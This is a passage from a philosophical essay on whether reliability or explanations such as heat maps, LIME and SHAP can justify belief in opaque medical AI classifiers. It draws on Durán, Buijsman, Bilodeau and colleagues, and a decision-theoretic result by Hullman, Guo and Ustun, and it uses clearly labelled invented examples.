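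P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was lucky before)

A good record may be due to luck, so people need evidence that the system will continue to do well. Durán and Formanek proposed four "reliability indicators":

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on the core of a model or on some artificial simplification;
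- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

They also argue that explanations only move the problem of opacity elsewhere. If a second program explains the first, doctors need a reason to believe its explanation is correct. The second program may also be opaque, and explaining it would take a third.

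This regress shows that explanation methods need testing, but a reliabilist can't use it to dismiss them. If people can justifiably believe a well-tested classifier without understanding it, they can do the same with a well-tested explanation method. Some explanations, such as counterfactuals, don't need a second program, because an engineer can check them by altering the photograph and running the classifier again.

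Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say their account doesn't require it, but they also call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), a reply to critics, they return to the first position and say that nobody has to look inside the algorithm. They add that their list of indicators is not final and could include, for example, measures of a system's uncertainty.

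*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the account to algorithms throughout science and sorts the indicators into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example for a mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, data handling and tolerance of new conditions | It remains accurate on photographs from another hospital |
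| Scientific practice | The expertise and established knowledge that went into the system | Dermatologists chose the diagnostic categories and checked the labels |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities | Independent groups repeat the tests and argue about the results |

On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. Such a system produces true outputs most of the time, and people have designed, coded, used and maintained it in line with these indicators. Its reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and its track record is only evidence of that propensity.

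Durán's main example of accuracy without reliability is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this to show that the original result wasn't due to overfitting, or memorising quirks of the training photographs. Durán replies that the network's output couldn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network uses nothing that psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

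A reliabilist could reject the network for the simpler reason that most of its "criminal" labels could be wrong when it is used on the general public. About 40% of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, a far larger share than in most populations. Suppose the network classified 95% of each group correctly, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would label 95 criminals and 495 other people as criminals, so only about 16% of those labels would be right.

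Durán's stricter standard makes a difference only if a system proves accurate in use but has no basis in existing knowledge. He compares two versions of BenevolentAI, a program that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The real program includes known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, while an imaginary version makes the same recommendation by analysing data alone. Durán thinks researchers would not be justified in believing the imaginary version's recommendation until they had connected it with what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

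This qualifies the premise that people can test a system without knowing how it works, because someone has to know what its designers built into it. But that knowledge doesn't explain any particular output, so the conclusion still holds. The account is harder to apply than a simple accuracy test. Durán admits that he has no complete answer to the question of how to weigh conflicting indicators, and that an indicator may lose its value over time.

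### Which process the tests measure

The first premise is incomplete until someone specifies which process has to be reliable. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made this a standard objection. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a person who believes she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at that particular place and time. These processes may differ in reliability.

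The choice makes a large difference for the mole classifier. In the 2019 test, its "malignant" outputs were correct 56% of the time on unmarked skin, 28% on skin with pen marks and 88% on the cropped photographs. A doctor who believes a "malignant" label is relying on the same classifier in all three cases.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that almost every AI system would be unreliable if reliability were measured over all possible inputs. Many possible images are meaningless static, which an image classifier usually has no label for. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, for example labelling a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. Yet people who use a similar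 model only for ordinary road scenes seem to be justified in believing it.

Buijsman argues that the leading ways of defining processes don't support a narrower process, such as believing the model about ordinary road scenes. They depend on what goes on in the user's mind, and her evidence is always that the AI gave that output. He proposes keeping the process broad but measuring its reliability over a smaller range of cases, limited by the content of the belief and by how similar the inputs are to the actual one. For the doctor, the relevant figure would be how often "malignant" is correct for photographs like hers.

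This is a sensible way to read test results, but it doesn't specify what makes two photographs similar. They may look alike to a dermatologist but differ in a detail that changes the output. Testers could group photographs better if they knew what the classifier responded to. They can also discover this without an explanation, as the 2019 researchers did by photographing the same lesions with and without ink. The problem isn't unique to reliabilism, because an internalist who cites the study as her reason for believing an output must also decide which of its figures applies to her patient.

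### Conditions that differ from the test

Even a well-chosen reliability figure may be out of date, or may have been measured somewhere unlike the place where the system is used. The COVID-19 networks that relied on clues to the source of an X-ray did much worse in new hospitals. Vandenburgh focuses on one such clue, the space above a patient's shoulders, which tended to be larger in one of the image collections.

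Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. Those doctors may sometimes have been wrong, so the mismatch doesn't directly measure the system's errors, but the American results were clearly not enough to show how well it would work elsewhere.

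Conditions can also change over time in the same place. Fraud-detection systems used to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Buijsman notes that such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud when the pandemic changed what people bought.

Reliabilists can accept all of this, since they hold that a system has to be reliable where and when people use it. The remedy is more testing, and Smart and colleagues advise developers to check periodically whether a model still fits the population it is meant to serve. Such testing doesn't require an explanation of the outputs, but it does require enough cases. A clinic that sees ten melanomas a year would need many years to notice that its classifier's detection rate had fallen from 95% to 85%. On a reliabilist view, its doctors could lose their justification during that time without being able to tell.

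### Users who cannot assess the tests

The people who run a test may learn that a system is reliable, but most users only hear that it is. Buijsman describes users who know that someone tested the system and found it accurate, but who have no time or opportunity to check its outputs. They couldn't tell a good test from a bad one. As Durán warns, developers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily by selecting the data and adjusting the settings.

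A strict reliabilist will reply that users don't have to assess anything. Smart and colleagues borrow an example from Feldman in which an expert and a novice both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice is guessing. But even the expert can't describe exactly how she recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues suggest that a trained classifier is like the expert.

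It is harder to say whether the user's process is reliable. If a doctor downloads a skin app at random and it happens to be excellent, her process is reliable if we describe it as believing this app, but unreliable if we describe it as believing whatever app she finds. This is the generality problem again, and many people would say she resembles the novice.

More plausibly, she needs some reason to think the app is reliable, and she can get one from experts. She already relies on them to judge drugs whose trials she has never examined. Her belief is then only as well supported as their judgment, which is a reason to want testers with no stake in the result. Durán cites reports that many claims about Watson for Oncology were exaggerated.

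Durán and Jongsma agree with one of their critics that doctors can't be expected to be programmers too. But they think doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. For example, a dermatologist could notice that a photograph was blurred or showed only part of the lesion.

An explanation wouldn't free her from relying on experts. She can't tell by looking at a heat map whether it is faithful to the classifier, so she would need someone to vouch for the map as well.

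### Justified belief without knowledge

Vandenburgh accepts that reliable systems can justify beliefs but argues that trusting them requires knowledge. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock, when it happens to be 8:14, has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time. Similarly, a COVID-19 detector may be right about a patient partly because of how much space there was above his shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that a belief must be safe to count as knowledge, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. If the patient could just as easily have stood differently and received the wrong result, a doctor who believes the output doesn't know it is correct.

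A process can also be reliable just because the condition it checks for is rare. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time. Simple reliabilism seems to imply that a doctor is justified in believing it. That is less absurd than it sounds, because she could have justifiably believed the same thing about a typical patient before running the program. The program is useless because it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Anyone who tested it would see this immediately, because it would miss every case of the disease.

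The demand for knowledge doesn't refute the argument, because the argument is about justification. Vandenburgh's case that justification isn't enough relies on the principle that people should believe only what they know. This strict principle implies that a doctor shouldn't have believed an excellent blood test on the rare occasion when it was wrong, even though she had no way of knowing it was wrong.

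Safety is still worth testing for, because it concerns what the system would have done in slightly different circumstances. Vandenburgh thinks interpreting a model helps most when people use it to test for safety. An explanation might suggest that the space above the shoulders matters, but researchers would have to crop some images and rerun the network to find out whether removing it changes the diagnosis.

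### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that people can be justified in believing a reliable black box, and conclude that calls for explainability are probably misplaced when they concern belief. But they object that reliability doesn't justify decisions with serious consequences for other people. Some American courts, for example, use risk scores in deciding whether to release prisoners. A prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to the model, and no one can hold the model accountable for its mistakes. They argue that people must be able to challenge such decisions and that a person must be accountable for them. They call for a moral "wrapper" of carefully designed human procedures around the model's outputs.

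This leaves the original argument intact, and its defenders largely agree. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors need justified beliefs before they act, but that such beliefs are not enough to justify acting. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and say they are putting safety first. In the commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this reasoning compelling but still see grounds for fear, starting with the gap between justified belief and justified action.

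### Accurate systems and good decisions

Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* challenges Krishnan and London while accepting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He argues that a system's accuracy doesn't determine how good the final decisions are, because in high-risk settings a person usually makes them. He is asking whether it is right to use opaque systems, and says he isn't claiming that epistemic justification requires explanations.

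An invented example shows how far a classifier's accuracy can differ from that of a doctor who uses it. Out of 100 moles, the classifier diagnoses 90 correctly and the doctor, working alone, 80. They are both right on 75 and both wrong on 5. Of the remaining 20, the classifier is right on 15 and the doctor on 5. The classifier's accuracy stays at 90%, but the doctor's final accuracy depends on when she follows it. She will be right 90 times if she always follows it and 80 times if she always keeps to her own opinion. If she overrules it only when it is wrong, she will be right 95 times. If she gives way only when her own opinion is right, she will be right 75 times.

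Buijsman argues that people often rely on AI too little or too much, and that good explanations should help, though he concedes that the evidence for this is limited. He also thinks explanations help people correct mistakes over time. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but many errors are subtler, and it is hard to dispute a system's reasoning without knowing what it was. He grants that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based objection to it.

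Since current methods rarely provide the explanations he wants, Buijsman proposes giving AI a different role. People should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, where the human merely checks it, and should use AI to support other parts of the process. He gives three examples:

- For suspected sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would do most to reduce uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results that they understand.
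- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays the claims that it scores highly. All the others go to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every refusal.

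Some of the final decisions in these cases rely on the AI. The insurer pays claims because the system is reliable, and Buijsman says that computational reliabilism can justify this. In the screening trial, a woman might have further tests only because an opaque system flagged her mammogram, but nobody has to believe that she has cancer to test her. A dermatology clinic could similarly use a mole classifier to select lesions for biopsy and leave the diagnosis to the pathologist.

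## Whether an explanation can justify belief in a single output

Even if reliability alone can justify belief, an explanation might still give a doctor a further reason to believe the label on a particular mole. A more ambitious argument holds that it usually adds little. What follows is a reconstruction that joins claims different writers have made separately:

1. An explanation supports a user's belief in an output only if she is justified in believing the explanation.
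2. Even a faithful explanation identifies what led the model to its output, not whether that is a sign that the output is true.
3. To close this gap, the user needs either knowledge of the subject or a record of how often outputs with such explanations are correct.
4. Users with that knowledge can often judge the case unaided, and users without it can't use the explanation.
5. Therefore, explanations usually add little to a user's justification for believing an output.

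Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend a version of the first premise, that an explanation must itself be trustworthy before it can make a system trustworthy. Oh and Jin defend the second. Muralidharan and Savulescu rely on a similar distinction when they separate openness about how an algorithm works from an understanding of why its decision is correct. Zerilli accepts much of the third, because he leaves it to people who know the subject to judge whether a model's reasons are good. The fourth premise's claim about laypeople comes from Grote and Paulo, who argue, as Huang and Grote report, that interpreting explanations takes a mixture of statistical literacy and subject knowledge that laypeople can't be expected to have. Its claim about knowledgeable users is added here because the argument needs it, and it is the easiest part to doubt.

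The third premise allows for a user who knows nothing about moles. A clinic could note which part of the photograph each heat map highlighted and what the biopsy later found. If "malignant" labels were right more often when the map covered the mole's border, such a map would be a reason to be more confident in the label. But the doctor could use a coloured light with the same record in the same way. The record would justify her belief, as a reliabilist would expect, even if she understood nothing about the classifier.

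### Whether users can believe the explanation

A doctor cannot check whether a heat map faithfully shows what the classifier responded to, and even researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge therefore propose two tests of consistency. A single method should give consistent explanations in related cases, and different methods should give the same explanation in comparable contexts. They require both because several methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, the methods might all tend to highlight sharp edges, regardless of what the classifier responded to.

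LIME and SHAP often fail the second test, but that doesn't always mean one of them is wrong, because they describe different things. LIME describes the model's outputs on altered copies of the photograph, and SHAP describes how the output differs from an average. A doctor who sees two coloured maps is unlikely to know this.

Some of the inconsistency is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. For instance, a mole's width and area rise and fall together. One network may rely more on width, and another that is just as accurate may rely more on area. A faithful ranking has to put width first for one network and area first for the other, so it can't stay the same.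 A doctor can still learn which feature her own clinic's network relied on. But if an update could reverse the order without changing the accuracy, she learns little about melanoma from the order, which supports the second premise.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more troubling result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, a set of other inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model with no other features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

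People often use such scores to predict the effect of a small change, such as whether darker pigment would raise the "malignant" score. The invented models in the table show how these predictions can be wrong. Each model has one feature, the darkness of the pigment on a scale from 1 to 5. The patient's mole has a darkness of 4, and the baseline contains one mole at each level.

| Model | Output at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Average | Score for this mole | Effect of slightly darker pigment |
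|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.3 | Raises the output |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.3 | Lowers the output |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | None |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | Raises the output |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the average output. Models A, B and C therefore receive the same score, although they respond to darker pigment in three different ways. Model D receives a score of zero, although darkness affects its output.

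The theorem generalises this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model ignores a feature or responds to it. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "ignores", and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "responds", each taken for the model on which she does worst. If she relies only on scores from a complete and linear method, then

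specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could reach this limit by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both. The proof works by changing a model's outputs for inputs far from the one in question until the average gives the desired score. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the patient's photograph and still have the same score, so she cannot use the score to tell them apart. The proof assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the immediate neighbourhood and that the models are flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

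These probabilities are for the worst case, so the scores may still work well for the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with how the output changed when they varied a feature. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature mattered, was little better than guessing. LIME and simple gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result may be less damaging than it sounds, because the features were single pixels and a dermatologist looks at whole regions.

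A score of +0.3 still correctly measures how far the output exceeds the average, but a user is likely to infer something false from it. The first premise requires her to be justified in believing the explanation as she understands it.

Developers can help her a good deal by testing the explanations. Peters suggests masking the highlighted features to see whether the model's performance falls, adding noise to see whether the explanation stays stable, and comparing LIME's explanations of different models trained on the same data. That comparison could mislead when features are correlated, because faithful explanations of equally accurate models may then have to differ. Masking is more direct, and it resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to run the model many times on altered inputs. But if someone covers the mole's border and runs the classifier again, the result is a better reason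 than the heat map to believe that the border mattered.

### Explanations as defeaters

Suppose the doctor's photograph includes a ruler, and a trustworthy explanation shows that the label "malignant" was mainly due to the ruler. The explanation is a defeater, much as the news about pen marks was, and a counterexample to the fourth premise. The clinic's receptionist couldn't diagnose a mole but knows that a ruler isn't a symptom. Recognising a bad basis for a diagnosis often takes far less knowledge than making the diagnosis.

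A ruler in the photograph can still be correlated with cancer. If doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, a classifier that responds to rulers may do better than chance on clinical photographs. But if this doctor put the ruler there because she was worried, the classifier's output only reflects her own suspicion and gives her no independent evidence.

An explanation can sometimes support belief in an output as well as weaken it. If explanations reveal a bad basis more often for wrong outputs than for correct ones, then an explanation that reveals none makes the output somewhat more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on where the errors come from. If most of a classifier's false alarms involve harmless moles with irregular borders, their heat maps will look just as sensible as those of real melanomas, and a sensible map will be almost no evidence that a flagged mole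 is a melanoma.

An explanation might also cancel a defeater (a reason to doubt the output). A doctor who notices a ruler in the photograph, and has heard that classifiers sometimes respond to rulers, could be reassured by a map that doesn't highlight it. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user asks whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem applies to such cases, so a SHAP score of zero for the ruler wouldn't establish that the classifier ignored it. The doctor would do better to crop the ruler out and run the classifier again.

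### Whether other tests are cheaper

That advice fits a reply that Huang and Grote attribute to Freiesleben and Grote (2023) and to Baron (2025). On this view, explanations are best understood as a sanity check, and developers have more efficient ways to deal with the failures that explanations might reveal. They can prepare the data better, for example by cropping every photograph before training, or add out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

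The reply is convincing about faults someone has already thought of. A fault like reliance on the ruler is also in the model rather than in one patient's photograph, so it makes more sense for a developer to find it once than for thousands of doctors to look for it in every heat map. But out-of-distribution detection wouldn't flag the ruler if the training photographs also contained rulers, and nobody crops out an object they don't suspect. An explanation may draw attention to something nobody had planned to test, which makes it useful for deciding which tests to run.

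### Users who know part of the answer

The fourth premise also does not account for people who know enough to recognise a good reason but not enough to have thought of it. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) describe a doctor who plans to give a patient one treatment and then consults an AI model, which recommends another. She finds that the recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to be genetically disposed to a certain disease, a fact she had overlooked, and she changes her mind. In another version, she notices that the model has wrongly associated a condition with the patient's ethnicity, and she keeps to her plan.

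This doctor couldn't have judged the case as well without help, but she was able to use the explanation. People in her position may gain more from explanations than novices or leading specialists do. A novice might not know how to investigate the link with ethnicity, while a specialist would probably have considered it already.

In the first version, though, she would have reached the same decision by simply deferring to the model, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. They think the explanation is valuable because she also gains knowledge she can use with other patients. Most of the justification for her new belief comes from the medical evidence she found when she followed up the explanation. If she had changed her mind as soon as she saw the word "ethnicity", she would have had little more reason to believe the recommendation than before.

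Their argument applies only to models that are simple enough to understand directly, or that come with a second model that closely approximates them. They take no position on whether such explanations are possible for the most accurate systems. If such explanations are not possible, a hospital would have to weigh their benefit against the loss of accuracy.

### Whether opacity prevents knowledge

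Some philosophers think that a doctor who believes a true output from a reliable but opaque system can still lack knowledge. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable, but AI systems can malfunction, he can't check this prediction, and a great deal depends on it. Schmidt and colleagues argue that if his belief is true, he is lucky, and that knowledge is incompatible with luck.

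Schmidt and colleagues support this with a version of the safety condition, the idea behind Vandenburgh's claim that a known belief could not easily have been wrong. Schwarz's *Epistemic luck* gives the condition in its usual form, which requires a belief to be true in all nearby possible worlds, meaning all the situations that could easily have come about. Schmidt and colleagues apply their version, Safety*, relative to the doctor's perspective. They argue that, from this perspective, his belief could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

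Schwarz objects that, under the usual safety condition, any true belief about something that could not easily have been otherwise is safe, however the person came to hold it. If the biology of the tumour already ensures that the cancer will return, belief in a broken machine's correct prediction would be safe in the usual sense. Safety* seems to avoid this result because it takes the doctor's perspective into account, and he can't tell that the machine hasn't misled him.

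But a condition that depends on what a doctor can rule out may exclude too much. Doctors read potassium levels from laboratory analysers that can also malfunction, and they usually can't check a result themselves. If they still know their patients' potassium levels, the analyser must differ from the AI system in some relevant way. One possible difference is that technicians understand the analyser and regularly run control samples through it. A hospital could also run control cases through an AI system, which would make an undetected malfunction less likely without explaining any prediction.

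An explanation would help in the same way only if it made malfunctions noticeable. A heat map would do this if a faulty system produced strange maps, but not if it produced ordinary maps alongside wrong predictions. In any case, the conclusion, like Vandenburgh's, is about knowledge and does not undermine the doctor's justification.

### Public reasons for AI-based results

Scientists face a similar problem when they have to persuade one another. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that researchers constantly depend on results they can't check, and that they manage this by trusting people who can be held accountable. An AI system can't take responsibility for anything, so researchers can only rely on it, and Koskinen describes that reliance as blind when the system is opaque. In a later reply to Peters, she added that explanation methods don't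 solve the problem, because they don't give other researchers everything they need to evaluate whether a result is valid and so don't provide public reasons that justify it.

Peters answers that human minds are opaque as well. He imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She cites amyloid plaques in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of all her previous classifications. These are strong reasons, although neither she nor anyone else can be sure that nothing irrelevant influenced her. Peters argues that if they are good enough, an AI system could in principle provide the same sort of reasons, with an explanation method to highlight the plaques. He traces Koskinen's pessimism to internalist assumptions that he thinks she should give up.

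He doesn't think accuracy is enough for scientists to trust the developers of an opaque system. He wants AI experts to have validated the system, scientists to have helped design it, and its explanations to be plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful. He also objects that Koskinen's view gives developers too little responsibility. They choose the training data and decide how to test and correct the system, so they are responsible for how well it meets scientific standards even if they can't follow its calculations.

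The comparison with human minds is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency. It is less clear that the explanation in Peters's example does much to justify believing the neuroradiologist. Two of her three reasons concern her training and record, which are evidence of reliability. The third is persuasive because medical research has already linked the plaques with Alzheimer's disease and she knows this. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* adds that in clinical diagnosis, a colleague's opacity differs from a deployed model's because the colleague can be questioned and is accountable for her judgment.

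Koskinen worries partly about values, since a classification may involve morally or socially unacceptable choices. Peters replies that LIME and SHAP can show whether a sensitive feature such as race or gender unduly affected an output. He is too confident, at least about SHAP. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a feature can score zero even if changing it would change the output. Researchers who want to assure the public that a sensitive feature didn't affect an output should change the feature, run the model again, and check correlated features too.

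### Weighing an output with other evidence

Peters suggests that trust in AI-based research comes in degrees. A doctor's confidence in a single output can also vary by degree, and she then has to work out how to combine the output with everything else she knows. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses this problem for systems that are much better placed than their users to know about some subject.

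One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism and rejects, is that the output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if a classifier is right more often than a doctor, she will apparently do best by always adopting its answer, since mixing in her own judgment would only bring back some of her errors. Lange objects that the classifier may have missed something the doctor knows, and that its opacity and usual success encourage her to assume it has taken everything into account. Lange also objects that she would give up her own reasons without getting any in return.

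Lange defends a total evidence view instead, on which the output is one reason to be weighed with the user's own. The user should normally defer to the system, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
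- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth circumstance shows the flaw in the argument from track records. If the doctor has seen only the photograph, and the classifier reads photographs better than she does, her impression may be worth little. But if she also knows that the mole has doubled in width since the spring, she has evidence that the classifier lacked, and she would waste it by simply adopting the label. She doesn't need an explanation to know that the classifier lacked this evidence, because she knows it received a single photograph. An explanation could be more useful with a system that reads a patient's whole medical record, where it is harder to guess what the system took into account.

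Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, since the user defers whenever none of the four circumstances applies. When one does apply, the rule doesn't specify how much weight she should give her own reasons. To decide that, she has to know how far her evidence overlaps with the system's. Suppose she already suspects melanoma because of the irregular border, and the classifier also outputs melanoma. If it responded to the same border, its output partly repeats evidence she has already counted. Its output should raise her confidence more if it responded to the pigment, which she had not considered, because it is then more like a second opinion.

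A faithful explanation could help her tell these cases apart, even if it gave her no independent reason to think the pigment is a sign of cancer. A record of how often moles turn out to be malignant when she and the classifier agree would be even more useful, but one doctor may not see enough melanomas to compile it.

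## A formal result on how much information an explanation can add

How much a doctor gains from an explanation depends on what she already knows. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to measure this gain by how much the explanation improves a particular decision. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from them. Such an explanation can help real doctors only in the ways they fall short of this ideal.

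A decision task in their framework has four parts:

- a state s, the fact the user doesn't know, such as whether a lesion is malignant;
- a set of actions a, such as taking a biopsy or not;
- a utility u(a, s), the score for taking action a in state s;
- a probability distribution p, which covers how often each state occurs and which signals accompany it.

A signal is anything the user observes before she acts. The dermatologist's signals are the photograph X, the classifier's prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. The best expected score that anyone can reach with a signal V is

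R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

An ideal reasoner who receives a signal works out how probable each state is given that signal, then chooses the action with the highest expected score. R_V is the average of this highest expected score over all the signals she might receive. Without a signal, she has to treat every patient alike, and her best expected score is R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The value of the signal is R_V − R_∅.

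In the biopsy task that Hullman and colleagues use, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Taking no biopsy scores a fixed amount e. A doctor who thinks a lesion is malignant with probability q expects a score of q from a biopsy and e from leaving the lesion alone, so she should take the biopsy if q is greater than e.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier has flagged 100 lesions as malignant, and 80 of them are. In 60 cases the explanation cites the lesion's border, and 57 of those lesions are malignant. In the other 40, it cites a ruler in the photograph, and 23 of those are malignant. The table shows the best decision and its expected score for two values of e.

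| What the user knows | Lesions | Malignant | Probability | Best score if e = 0.7 | Best score if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 (biopsy) | 0.80 (biopsy) |
| Flag, and explanation cites border | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.95 (biopsy) | 0.95 (biopsy) |
| Flag, and explanation cites ruler | 40 | 23 | 0.575 | 0.70 (no biopsy) | 0.575 (biopsy) |
| Average with explanation | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

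A user who sees only the flag should be 0.80 confident that the lesion is malignant. The explanation raises her confidence to 0.95 or lowers it to 0.575. If e is 0.7, she no longer takes a biopsy when the explanation cites the ruler, and her expected score rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. If e is 0.5, she takes a biopsy whatever the explanation cites, so her confidence changes but her expected score does not.

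For values of e between 0.575 and 0.80, the explanation adds 0.4 × (e − 0.575) to the score. The gain peaks at 0.09 when e is 0.80, the point at which a user who saw only the flag would be undecided, and falls to zero when e reaches 0.95. A clinic that takes a biopsy whenever there is a one-in-ten chance of melanoma has an e of 0.1, so this explanation would never affect its decisions. Few clinics would choose an e of 0.7, since 23 of the 40 lesions they left alone would be malignant. The scoring is crude because leaving a melanoma gets the same score as leaving a harmless mole.

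The user's confidence after seeing the explanation averages 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.80, the same as without it. Explanations can therefore justify more confidence in some outputs only if they justify less in others. If a system's explanations looked equally convincing for all outputs, they would give her no reason to change her confidence in any of them.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

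Now suppose that the user also has the photograph, knows how often lesions with photographs like it are malignant, and can reason without limit. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

She does exactly as well without the explanation as with it. The explanation program takes only the photograph and the prediction as inputs, so she could work out what it would produce. In the example, she could sort the 100 lesions into the border group and the ruler group by herself. If e is 0.7, she would score at least 0.85 without an explanation, and possibly more if the photographs contained other clues.

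The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding random noise, without more information about the state. For example, a nurse who reads 38.6°C on a thermometer and reports only "fever" has garbled the reading. The relevant half of the theorem, as given in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), is that an ideal reasoner never does better with the garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision.

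Hullman and colleagues apply the theorem in both directions. They write the explanation program as Z = ℰ(X, Ŷ). For any state s, the probability of seeing a particular photograph, prediction and explanation together is then

p(x, ŷ, z | s) = 1[z = ℰ(x, ŷ)] · p(x, ŷ | s)

The first factor is 1 if z is what the program produces from x and ŷ, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on s, so anyone could add the explanation to the other two signals without knowing whether the lesion is malignant. The three signals together are therefore a garbling of the photograph and prediction, and can't be worth more. In the other direction,

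p(x, ŷ | s) = Σ_z p(x, ŷ, z | s)

Throwing away the explanation is a garbling of the three signals, so the photograph and prediction alone can't be worth more than all three. The two scores must be equal.

The proof assumes that the program always gives the same explanation for the same photograph. LIME doesn't, because it greys out patches at random, but the result still holds because Blackwell's theorem allows for random noise and these random choices have nothing to do with cancer. The result also holds if the doctor knows something the classifier doesn't, such as how fast the mole has grown. The program didn't use that fact either, so an ideal reasoner who knows it still gains nothing from the explanation.

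This result does not show that explanations are useless. As Hullman and colleagues point out, the same reasoning makes the classifier's prediction useless to their ideal reasoner, because the classifier computes it from the photograph she already has. People who find a classifier useful differ from this ideal reasoner, and they might find an explanation useful for the same reasons.

### Users without the whole input

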